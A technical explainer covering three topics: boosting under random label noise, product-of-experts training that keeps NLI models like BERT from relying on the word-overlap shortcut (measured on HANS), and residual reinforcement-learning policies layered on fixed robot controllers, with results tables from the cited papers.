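Giving more weight to mistakes also gives more weight to wrong labels. In the earlier example, mislabeled posts made up about 28% of the log of failures. Balancing the log with an equal weight of apparently correct decisions halves that share to about 14%, which is still seven times their share of all posts. AdaBoost can increase the share further in later rounds, because it counts a correct answer on a mislabeled post as an error and gives the post more weight. Schapire notes in his overview that the examples with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabeled or ambiguous. This helps in finding label errors, but a large number of such examples can seriously damage the classifier.

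Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that the problem goes beyond AdaBoost's weights. Their theorem covers any booster that minimises a convex loss which falls towards zero as a prediction becomes more confidently right and keeps rising, never less steeply, as it becomes more confidently wrong. For every such loss, and every rate of random label flips between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a weighted vote can classify perfectly when the labels are clean, but on which the booster gets half of the examples wrong after training on the noisy labels. Neither stopping early nor fixing a limit on the total voting weight in advance prevents this.

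The proof uses four examples and two base hypotheses, but a larger version that Long and Servedio tested is easier to follow. Each example has 21 features, each either +1 or −1. Each feature serves as a base hypothesis, and the majority of the 21 gives the true label. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features agree with the label. In another quarter, only the first 11 agree. In the remaining half, 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 agree.

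When noise flips the label of an example whose features all agree, every feature is wrong about it, and the loss is very large unless all the votes are small. With small votes, a majority of 11 to 10 gives a score close to zero. The booster can then lower the total loss by shifting weight to the first 11 features. This makes a quarter of the examples much more secure but causes many slight errors in the half where only 5 of those 11 features agree. With 10% of labels flipped, the average training error over 100 datasets was 33% for AdaBoost. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, two variants that penalize large errors less, averaged 30% and 27%. A simple majority vote would have had a training error of about 10%, all of it from the flipped labels.

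Freund (2009) responded in *A more robust boosting algorithm* by giving up convexity. His algorithm, RobustBoost, starts with a target for the share of examples it may get wrong. As training goes on, it reduces the weight of examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a flipped label eventually stops influencing the result. He tested it on Long and Servedio's design and on another artificial problem, from Mease and Wyner, in which the label depends on the sum of 5 of 20 random numbers.

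| Error against the true labels (%) | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio's design, 10% of labels flipped | 24.3 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
| Mease and Wyner's problem, 10% flipped | 11.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Mease and Wyner's problem, 20% flipped | 15.6 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

The 0.9% is for the better of two settings, and the other gave 5.5%. This remedy could cause problems for a component that corrects fixed rules. If training starts from confident rules, their real failures are also far on the wrong side, and the scores don't distinguish them from label errors. A booster that discounts such examples might discount the gap the owner wants it to learn.

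A convex loss can resist random label flips if it gives mistakes no extra weight, but boosting relies on that extra weight. Without it, the weights never change, so the weak algorithm can return the same hypothesis in every round. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found a simple dataset on which minimising one such loss gives 50% error even with clean labels.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the weighted vote is at fault. They wrote a booster that also minimises a convex loss but can build several kinds of model. On the four-example dataset, weighted votes still failed, while a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier made the best possible predictions. The tree needed only one step. All four examples have the same true label, so a constant answer is correct. A tree can give a constant answer without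 splitting the data, but the two-feature vote can't because it has no constant term.

This convincingly shows that convexity alone doesn't cause the failure, but a dataset where the answer is always the same is a very easy test for a tree. The analysis also assumes that the training data cover every possible case. Long and Servedio had already pointed to boosters that tolerate random noise by building a branching program, which is similar to a tree. None of these results shows what happens when label errors cluster in the cases where the rules also fail.

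### Hand-written rules as the first hypothesis

Schapire's bound depends on the error rate of h₁, not its origin, so a hand-written filter can take its place. The balanced stream and the disagreement-based gate then work in the same way. In one respect, hand-written rules suit the role better than a trained hypothesis. AdaBoost reuses the same examples in every round, and a hypothesis fitted to them may have memorised some, so its error rate on them can be lower than on new cases. If nobody adjusted the rules to the labeled posts, their mistakes on those posts are a fair sample of their mistakes elsewhere.

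AdaBoost's update also extends to rules that sometimes give no answer. Schapire's overview gives the example of a spam rule that looks for the phrase "buy now" and gives no answer for other messages. Suppose the rule answers on 200 of 1,000 emails and is right about 180 of them. In the version of AdaBoost for hypotheses that can output zero, the 180 correct emails as a group end up with the same weight as the 20 mistakes, about 6.5% of the total for each group. The 800 emails the rule doesn't cover share the remaining 87%. The next hypothesis therefore trains mostly on those 800, with enough weight on the other emails to discourage it from reversing the rule's answers.

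Boosting's guarantee of improvement is harder to transfer. It requires an algorithm that beats guessing on every reweighting of the data, and a forum may not have one. If the rules already capture the obvious patterns, the remaining mistakes may have little in common.

The bound also requires h₂ and h₃ to be as accurate on their harder data as h₁ is on ordinary cases. Suppose the rules are wrong on 100 posts in 1,000, but each learned hypothesis is wrong on 30% of its own training distribution. If h₂'s errors are spread evenly, it shares 30 of the rules' mistakes and disagrees with the rules on 340 posts. h₃ gets 30% of those wrong, which is 102. The combination therefore makes 132 mistakes, compared with 100 for the rules alone. Schapire's procedure includes a check that returns h₁ by itself when it is already accurate enough, and a system built around good rules needs a similar check.

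Boosting also gives no special authority to the first hypothesis, h₁. Its bounds limit only total errors, so the combined vote can introduce any number of negative flips (cases h₁ got right and the vote gets wrong) as long as it repairs more cases than that. This is reasonable when h₁ is one rough guess among many. If h₁ is a safety specification or a published policy, some of its decisions may have to stand regardless of the vote, and the owner has to build that restriction into the gate.

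## What does a classifier learn when a simple rule already accounts for the easy cases?

A boosting algorithm can start from a fixed model's scores and train new models on the remaining errors. Starting in 2019, several groups of language researchers did something similar with neural networks. They froze a simple model that relies on a known shortcut, then trained a larger network in combination with it. The frozen model corresponds to the fixed rules, and the larger network to the learned policy. They then tested the larger network alone, so the scores show what it learned both where the shortcut works and where it fails.

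### The word-overlap shortcut

Most of these experiments use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether sentence B follows from sentence A. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs, each labeled "entailment" (B follows), "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A classifier could get this pair right by assuming that B follows whenever all of B's words occur in A. That assumption would give the wrong answer if A were "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words.

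*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 MNLI pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, A contains a negation and B doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can fit those with a second shortcut about negation, which leaves 128 pairs as clear evidence against the first shortcut.

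McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether networks rely on overlap. It has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and in every pair all the words of B occur in A. B follows from A in only half of the pairs. For example, it doesn't follow when A is "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and B is "The artist slept". A classifier that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

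They trained four networks on MNLI, including BERT, a language model with 110 million adjustable numbers that was then among the best. All four were almost always right on the HANS pairs where B follows from A, but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where it doesn't. BERT never gave the right answer when A and B differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

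### What the frozen model does to the gradient

For a given pair, let b be the probabilities that the frozen shortcut model gives to the labels, and p the probabilities that the main network gives. Training uses a combination of the two called a *product of experts*:

q = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If y is the right label, the loss is −log q(y), and training changes only the main network. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the network's score for a label changes. For the right label, its size is

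1 − q(y).

Suppose the network assigns p = 0.5 to each of two labels. If the shortcut model assigns 0.95 to the right label, then q(y) is also 0.95 and the gradient is 0.05. If it assigns 0.05 to the right label, the gradient is 0.95. Without the shortcut model, the gradient would be 0.5 in both cases. The network therefore learns little from a pair that the shortcut model classifies confidently and correctly, because the combined prediction is already close to the right answer.

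Pairs that the shortcut gets wrong continue to influence training even after the network has learned them. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.95 and the shortcut model gives it 0.05, the combined probability q(y) is only 0.5, and the gradient is 0.5 instead of the 0.05 it would be in ordinary training. The network's probability has to reach 0.997 before q(y) reaches 0.95.

When there are two labels and the network gives both equal probability, these gradients equal the weights in boosting from a fixed model's scores, so the shortcut model's confidence matters in the same way. If its confidence matches its accuracy, the easy pairs and the exceptions balance, and the network gains nothing by simply reversing the shortcut. If the shortcut model is overconfident, the exceptions outweigh the easy pairs and the network learns to oppose it.

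### The experiments of 2019

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, added the scores of the two models, which amounts to the same formula. Their most effective shortcut model used hand-picked features, such as which words the sentences share and whether they contain "not". HANS has a group of pairs for each of three versions of the shortcut. On the pairs where B doesn't follow from A, training with the frozen model raised BERT's F1 score from 7.8 to 70.9 when B reuses words from A in any order, from 0.4 to 41.2 when B is an unbroken stretch of A, and from 11.9 to 61.0 when B is a complete clause or phrase of A. The scores on pairs where B does follow also rose, from about 67 to between 71 and 77.

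Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. It fell much further for two weaker networks, from 78.1% to 68.9% and from 72.2% to 58.8%.

He and colleagues also tried deleting every training pair that the shortcut model got right and training BERT on the rest. BERT's ordinary accuracy dropped to 51.7%. On HANS, its F1 scores were between 4.7 and 10.0 where B follows and about 66 to 67 where it doesn't, close to the 0 and 66.7 that a classifier would score by always answering "doesn't follow". BERT had therefore nearly learned the reverse of the shortcut, and a model trained only on a log of failures should be expected to have the same fault.

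Removing the overlap shortcut may not explain all the gains from the product itself. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with a frozen model, but for only four in ordinary training. Training with a frozen model that saw only sentence B, and so couldn't detect overlap, still raised the score in the first group from 7.8 to 79.8.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five overlap features as the frozen model. Training BERT in a product with this classifier raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. The modest gain on HANS combines two large changes in opposite directions. Averaged over the three groups, accuracy rose from 26% to 71% where the shortcut fails, but fell from 98% to 65% where it works. The network had learned something other than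 the shortcut, since no rule based on overlap alone could score well above 50% on both halves. But it also failed on about a third of the examples that the shortcut would have gotten right.

Clark and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because the combination is already mostly right on the easy cases, so the network has little need to solve them and in effect has less training data. Ideally, they write, training would force the network to solve those cases by other means, but the product reduces the pressure to solve them at all.

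### When the network learns to oppose the shortcut

According to probability theory, the product gives the right combined answer if the labels are equally common and, once the label is known, the shortcut's features carry no information about the rest of the input. The second condition fails whenever something else in the input indicates that the shortcut is unreliable, as quotation marks could for a forum's word filter.

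Clark and colleagues tested this by adding artificial tokens to MNLI. In 80% of pairs, a token at the start of sentence B matched the label with 90% probability, and a "0" was added at the end. In the other 20%, the first token was random and a "1" was added at the end. The shortcut model received only the first token, so it was equally confident in both groups. The main network received the whole input, so it could detect when the shortcut model was likely to be wrong.

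The network learned to cancel the shortcut model's influence there. When the input contained a "1", it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by the first token, compared with 33% for an unbiased network. This made the combination more accurate in training but was an error once the shortcut model was removed.

Their remedy was a learned weight g(x) that can differ from case to case:

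q = softmax(log p + g(x)·log b)

With g(x) = 1, this is the plain product, and with g(x) = 0, it ignores the shortcut model. The weight can't be negative, so it can't by itself reverse the shortcut. In the artificial test, g(x) was close to 0 where the token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. The network gave the label indicated by the token 34.5% of the time, almost the unbiased figure. Accuracy on test pairs with random tokens was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the product and 75.8% with the learned weight.

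On real data, though, the network can learn the shortcut itself and set the weight near zero everywhere. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that is lower when the weighted shortcut model strongly favours one label. The learned weight helped on questions about pictures, where the most common answers in the test differed from those in training. Accuracy there was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the product, 48.7% with the learned weight and 52.1% with the penalty as well. With BERT on HANS, however, the learned weight reached only 64.0%, or 66.2% with the penalty, both below the plain product. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so the results that use it are probably somewhat too high.

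### Repairing the loss on ordinary cases

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that the product's losses on MNLI came largely from pairs that the shortcut model could solve. They proposed still making full use of these pairs but lowering the network's target confidence on them. They trained an ordinary BERT as a "teacher", then raised each of its probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the right label, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They then trained a second BERT to reproduce these softened probabilities.

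Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.95. The new target for that label is about 0.57 if β is 0.9, and about 0.93 if β is 0.1. The right label is still the more likely one in both cases, so the network still learns the easy answer, but with little confidence when β is 0.9.

Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. In the same comparison, the product reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's test set. Some of the improvement was unrelated to the shortcut, since training a second BERT on the teacher's unmodified probabilities alone raised the HANS score to 64.4%.

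The repair worked less well where the shortcut solved more of the training data. In spotting duplicate questions, overlap alone could solve almost 80% of the training examples. The product raised accuracy on difficult non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on ordinary duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8%. The softened targets lost about half as much accuracy on ordinary duplicates, scoring 85.0%, but reached only 19.8% on the difficult non-duplicates.

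Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used no hand-picked features. Their frozen model was a very small version of BERT, trained on MNLI in the ordinary way. It learned the overlap shortcut by itself, scoring 99.8% on HANS cases where the shortcut works and 0.4% where it fails. To limit the drop in accuracy on ordinary cases, they added 0.3 times the main network's ordinary loss to the loss of the product. This recovered much of the lost accuracy but gave up some of the gains on the exceptions.

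The frozen model's capacity mattered greatly. When Sanh and colleagues replaced the small model with one about ten times larger, the main network scored 97% on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails, 3% on those where it works, and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. They explain that a stronger frozen model is confident and correct on more examples, so these contribute less to training. Overconfidence may also have contributed, because a larger model can fit its own training data too closely, and the main network can then lower its loss by opposing it.

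Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, trained a separate small shortcut model for each label, because a single model that has to divide its probability among all the labels learns shortcuts more slowly. This later method kept more of the gains on the exceptions than adding the ordinary loss did, but it did slightly worse on the easy cases. The table compares these methods on BERT.

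| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Sanh and colleagues | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Product with overlap features, Clark and colleagues | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Product with a small BERT, Sanh and colleagues | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| The same plus ordinary loss, Sanh and colleagues | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| One shortcut model per label, Jeon and colleagues | 82.7 | 93.5 | 51.8 |

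Small differences in the HANS columns mean little, because scores on the examples where the shortcut fails had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points in the runs by Sanh and colleagues.

### Recent work and larger models

Researchers still use the product with models of BERT's size. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose shortcuts as short tests that a computer can run, such as whether sentence B contains "never". They then edited each pattern out of sentences without changing the right answer and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. A product built on the confirmed shortcuts raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT, and from 74.5% to 78.0% for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. Accuracy on MNLI fell only slightly.

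They also applied the product to toxic comments, where a classifier can use mentions of demographic groups as a shortcut to the label "toxic". Compared with a product built on single words that correlate with toxicity, theirs raised fewer false alarms on harmless comments that mention these groups, but missed more toxic comments aimed at those groups. This was true of all eight groups they checked.

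Larger models are much more accurate on ordinary examples but still rely on word overlap. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, on a small part of MNLI. The model scored 92.0% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 99.9% on examples where the shortcut works and 39.2% on examples where the shortcut fails.

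Their own method has no frozen model. It trains the network to predict the right label when it reads a description of the intended reasoning, but not when it reads a description of the misleading shortcut. This raised accuracy to 47.5% where the shortcut fails, with 98.7% where it works and 91.5% on MNLI. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy where the shortcut fails rose from 45.1% to 50.3%, with no loss on MNLI. The losses elsewhere are smaller than the product's were for BERT, but so are the gains. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

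The training data still need to contain exceptions to the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on generated pairs chosen so that B followed exactly when overlap was full. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut fell towards zero. The product can't correct for such data because, as He and colleagues point out, the main network gets no gradient when the shortcut model is certain and right on every training example.

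### Keeping the shortcut in use

The researchers discard the shortcut model after training, but an owner who trains a component to fill gaps keeps the rules. Utama and colleagues added the frozen shortcut model back to a network trained with the product. Accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the score on HANS also fell back to BERT's poor level. Combining the two models as in training therefore worked badly on cases chosen to defeat the shortcut.

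Using the network alone has the opposite problem. Suppose the accuracies that Clark and colleagues measured on HANS also held for the 2,419 MNLI pairs with full overlap. The network trained with the product would then repair 186 of the shortcut's 261 mistakes, but it would spoil 762 of its 2,158 correct answers. Ordinary BERT would repair 69 and spoil 35, and the network of Jeon and colleagues would repair 135 and spoil 140. At the first two sets of rates, the product beats ordinary training only if exceptions make up more than about 43% of the overlap pairs. (HANS's template sentences are unusual, so the losses on real text could be smaller.)

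A gate that sent the network only the 261 exceptions would keep all of the repairs and cause none of the losses. But the exceptions are the pairs where every word of B occurs in A and B still doesn't follow. To pick them out perfectly, the gate would have to solve the task itself on every pair the shortcut applies to.

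## Does a residual policy change only what the base controller gets wrong?

A residual policy usually changes more than the base controller's mistakes. It adds a learned correction to each action of a fixed base controller, and training reinforces any correction that raises the total reward, even if it alters behaviour that already worked. Unlike the frozen shortcut models, the base controller stays in use after training, so the two parts have to work together in every state the robot reaches.

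### The formula and the training procedure

Two groups proposed the method independently in 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write it as

executed action = π(s) + f(s),

where s is the state, π is the base controller and f is the residual, a neural network. Training changes only f. The gradient of the sum with respect to the network's adjustable numbers doesn't involve π, so the controller can be any program that outputs an action, including a list of hand-written rules.

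For the learner, the controller is part of the environment. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the residual acts in an environment where that probability is

T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, π(s) + a, s′).

If the controller commands 3 cm to the right and the residual commands 1 cm to the left, the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. The learner treats that movement as the effect of "1 cm to the left". An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this environment.

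Silver and colleagues wanted a method that never makes a good controller worse, so they set the last layer of the network to zero. The residual then starts at zero in every state, and the combined policy starts as a copy of the controller. Their algorithm also trains a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. An untrained critic's ratings are arbitrary and could quickly spoil a good starting policy, so Silver and colleagues first trained the critic alone until its loss fell below 1.0. For the same reason, Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021), in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, kept the residual at zero for the first million steps.

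These precautions only partly worked. In several of Silver and colleagues' tasks, the success rate dropped early in training, then recovered and surpassed the controller's. They attribute the drop to the critic, and found that training it to a lower loss beforehand made the drop smaller.

### Results on flawed controllers

Silver and colleagues tested six simulated manipulation tasks, each with a controller flawed in a different way. For the slippery-block task, they took a controller that pushed a block to a target almost perfectly and cut the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18. The robot then often pushed the block off the table or back and forth across the target. The results table gives approximate success rates for this task and four others.

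| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With residual | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Coarse planning | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Tuned for higher friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | Overshoots and oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly ten times the training |
| Drag a block with a hook | Sensitive to noise in the sensors | 15% | 80% | Almost none |
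| Drag varied objects with a hook past bumps | Designed for one block on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | Almost none |

In the sixth task, which they scored by reward, the residual improved on a controller that planned with a learned model.

Silver and colleagues write that the residual is a small correction when the base controller is nearly perfect, but that a poor controller's actions are merely "hints" about where to explore, and the final policy may have little in common with it. To separate these two roles, they trained another policy from scratch, using the controller only to suggest some of the actions during training. On the ordinary pushing task, this policy learned almost as fast as the residual, so much of the controller's value there came from guiding exploration. With the noisy hook, the policy trained from scratch was still failing almost every time after several million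 steps, long after the residual had reached its final level.

Better controllers make better starting points. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) compares residual policies added to two versions of a base policy for assembling a lamp, one trained for 100 steps and the other for 3,000. The residual policy added to the 3,000-step version learned faster and reached a higher final success rate.

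Overall success rates don't show negative flips. In the task with varied objects, a rise from 55% to 80% could mean that the residual repaired 25 trials in every 100 and spoiled none, or that it repaired all 45 failures and spoiled 20 successes. The robot's state includes neither the object's shape nor the position of the bumps, so the residual can't tell in advance which trials the controller would fail. In one successful trial, the trained robot seemed to lift the hook over obstacles and reached around the object at a wider angle than the controller did. Silver and colleagues suggest that it had learned one way of moving that suits most objects. Such a policy would also change the robot's movements in trials that the controller could have completed alone.

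The other 2018 experiment, by Johannink and colleagues, includes a more direct check. In the easy version of their block task, with the standing blocks aligned, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with the residual, just as it had without the residual. However, 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the count doesn't show whether the residual changed how the arm moved.

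Johannink and colleagues give the controller and the residual separate parts of the reward, but this doesn't confine the residual to its part. The robot can affect the blocks only by moving, so training has to optimise both parts together. In another test, they added a constant bias to the motor commands, and the residual learned to compensate for it. This bias causes an error in every state, so the correct residual is never zero.

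### Why the residual does not stay at zero

Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over all the states a robot visits, and the basic objective has no term for agreeing with the controller. Starting the residual at zero does not keep it there during training. If the critic is accurate, there is no incentive to change an action that is already the best possible, but the residual may still change an action that succeeds if another would earn more reward.

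In Silver and colleagues' pushing tasks, for example, an episode lasts 50 steps, and the robot earns one point for each step the block is at the target. A controller that gets the block there at step 40 succeeds but earns only about 10 points. If the residual policy gets it there at step 20 instead, the robot earns about 30. Turning a failure into a success at step 30 would add the same 20 points, so the reward doesn't favor fixing failures over speeding up successes.

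When several actions earn the same reward, training does not move the residual back towards zero. A single network also computes the corrections for all states, so training it to push more gently in one state changes its output in similar states.

Experiments on real robots suggest that residuals also change behaviour that already succeeds. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trained residuals for five insertion and cable-routing tasks. The average time per successful trial fell from 7.73 to 5.46 seconds, and on the easiest task from 6.37 to 2.67. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) found that successful trials became 9–22% shorter. The comparisons aren't exact, because the combined policy also completes trials that the base fails, but those are presumably harder and so probably raise the combined policy's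 average time.

This counts as spread, but most owners would welcome it, and some designers encourage it. *SPARR* (2026) describes a residual for assembly tasks that learns partly from a store of successful demonstrations. During training, the system adds to the store each new success that took fewer steps than the median demonstration.

A different training signal can remove the incentive to change what already works. In *Task-Error Residual Learning for Real-Robot Five-Ball Juggling*, Ploeger and Peters (2026) trained a residual on the size and direction of the task error instead of a single reward number. Their simplest and most reliable method multiplies the error by a fixed matrix to get the next change in the correction. If the error is zero, the change is zero, so a controller that was right from the start would keep a residual of zero. The robot arms dropped a ball on the first attempt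 and didn't fail again. However, the method needs an error with a direction, and in many tasks the only feedback is success or failure.

### States the controller was not designed for

Engineers normally tune a controller for the states it reaches by itself. A residual changes the next state, and the controller then acts from there, so even a good correction can make the controller's later actions wrong.

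Suppose a controller moves a gripper a tenth of the remaining distance to a fixed point at each step, but the gripper needs to wait 10 mm to the left of that point to avoid an obstacle. At the waiting position, the controller commands 1 mm to the right at every step, so the residual has to command 1 mm to the left for as long as the gripper waits, or the gripper will drift back toward the point. One useful change of position therefore makes the controller wrong at every step of the wait.

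The base policy may not help at all in states far from its usual ones. Kim and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, since the residual can correct mild deviations but can't recover from states far outside the base policy's training data.

The residual also depends on the controller, which is part of its environment, so replacing the controller changes the environment that the residual was trained for. Yoneda and colleagues trained residuals in simulation for a three-fingered robot, then used them on the real robot with altered controllers, without time to retrain. With their most complete controller, adding the residual raised the mean reward at three of four difficulty levels and lowered it slightly at the easiest. With a simpler controller that only regulated the fingers' forces, adding the residual lowered the mean reward at three of the four levels. They ran only ten trials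 per condition and the results varied widely, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Limiting the size of the correction

In most of Silver and colleagues' tasks, each component of the action and of the residual can range from −1 to 1. If the controller outputs 0.6, a residual of −0.6 cancels it. Limiting the residual to ±0.1 would keep the executed action between 0.5 and 0.7.

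A bound on the residual limits how far the robot can depart from the controller in one step, but the residual can still change the action at every step, and small changes add up. Over 50 steps, a constant residual of 0.1 adds as much movement as five full-sized actions, unless the controller corrects for it.

A tight bound on the residual can also prevent necessary corrections. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that the best action may be far from the base's proposal when the base has learned from few demonstrations. Its method gives the learned policy the base's proposal as an input and lets it output the executed action directly. The size of the correction can then vary from state to state, but the action is no longer guaranteed to stay near the proposal. A fixed bound, by contrast, must be large enough to correct the worst failure, so it allows equally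 large changes in states where the controller works well.

*Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning With Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) tested Policy Decorator, an existing method that bounds the residual and lets it act more often as training proceeds. On three simulated tasks, even after a search for good settings of Policy Decorator's bound, it was still improving when the paper's own method had levelled off. A standard residual, with no bound and no limit on when it acts, improved on the base controller only in the easiest task.

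A softer alternative is to penalise the size of the residual. Iavorskaia and colleagues add the squared size of the correction, multiplied by 0.005, to the loss. Unlike the basic objective, this pushes the correction towards zero, while still allowing a large one where the reward justifies it. However, a correction of a given size incurs the same penalty whether the base controller is right or wrong. They kept the penalty in all their tests of individual components, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

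### Acting only where the base is uncertain

The method that Dodeja and colleagues propose has an explicit gate:

executed action = π(s) if the base's uncertainty is below τ, and π(s) + f(s) otherwise.

They measure uncertainty in two ways. One is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the base's training data. The other is the amount of disagreement among several base policies trained for the same task. At first the threshold τ is high, so the residual acts only in the states where the base is least certain. It then shrinks according to

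τ = U · exp(−step / decay rate),

where U is the starting value. With a decay rate of 400,000, the threshold falls to 37% of its starting value after 400,000 steps and to 5% after 1.2 million. Eventually it is practically zero and the residual acts in every state. The gate therefore restricts exploration during training, but it doesn't confine the finished policy.

Dodeja and colleagues also tried keeping the gate partly closed. With a constant threshold, the combined policy couldn't outperform the base. With a threshold that shrank to a minimum above zero, it improved, but ended with a lower success rate than when the threshold shrank to zero. This is the clearest evidence here that restricting where the residual policy can act lowers performance. Some of the useful corrections were evidently in states where the base was confident. They might fix confident mistakes or set up a later step,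 but we can't tell which from the success rates.

A gate of this kind relies on the base being correct when its uncertainty is low. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the base had learned from undirected play in which people often did not complete the task, so it could be close to its training data and still be wrong. When uncertainty was measured by distance from that data, the combined policy did no better than the base. Disagreement between base policies predicted errors better, and with that measure the residual did improve on the base.

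The restriction did help early in training. On a task with camera images, an ungated residual fell to 0% success soon after training began and recovered slowly. A gated residual on an ensemble of base policies avoided this drop, but with a single base policy it also tended to lose some performance at first.

### Learning from human interventions

People can show a residual where the base fails. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' system, called Res-HIL, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail or cause damage, then returns control once it can continue. Each intervention provides a target for the residual:

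target = the human's action − the base's action.

If the operator moves the gripper 5 mm to the left where the base controller would have moved it 3 mm to the right, the residual policy's target is 8 mm to the left. The system also subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last action before an intervention, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last.

Like a model trained only on a filter's mistakes, a residual trained only on interventions would have no examples of when to make no correction. Res-HIL avoids this by also using the same formula to compute targets for the original demonstrations. These targets should be close to zero because the base learned to imitate those demonstrations. Half of each training batch comes from a store that mixes demonstrations with interventions, and the other half comes from everything the robot has done.

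The table shows the percentage of successful trials from 50 fixed starting positions. For methods that learn online, this is the average over three training runs. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others. "Naive" is a residual that receives human interventions but lacks Res-HIL's zero start, reward penalties and targets. ResFiT is an earlier residual method that uses no interventions, and HIL-SERL uses interventions to train a complete policy without a frozen base.

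| Success (%) | Easy peg | Hard peg | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base from 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Res-HIL, 20 demonstrations | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Naive, 20 demonstrations | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Base from 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| ResFiT, 100 demonstrations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIL-SERL, 20 demonstrations | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

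The naive residual and ResFiT did worse than the base alone on every task. On the cable task with three cameras, the base trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded from 46 of the 50 starting positions. After 45 minutes of training, ResFiT failed from all 50, including the 46 where the base had succeeded. Other residuals have recovered from early drops, so ResFiT might have improved with more training.

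The targets seem to matter most. On the easy peg task, Res-HIL reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the zero start, it took 16 minutes to reach 100%. In half an hour, it reached 92% without the reward penalties and only 20% without the targets, which is below the base's 36%.

The vent task shows an advantage of keeping the base. The robot has to insert one edge of a lid before the other, because pushing the lid straight through can damage the parts. HIL-SERL learned to push it straight through in some trials, and would have scored 100% if those trials had counted as successes. Res-HIL kept to the prescribed order, presumably because the base had learned that order from the demonstrations and it needed no correction from the residual.

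Residuals can also learn from human corrections without reinforcement learning. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) tests whether such a residual should receive the base's action as an input. The success rate with this input was higher at flipping a book (100%, against 75% without it) but lower at fitting a belt (25%, against 70%). These results give no general reason to include or withhold it.

### Residuals on large pretrained robot policies

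Many recent base policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They can perform many tasks but are often imprecise when the robot touches something. Training a small residual takes less computation than retraining the whole model, and leaves the model unchanged.

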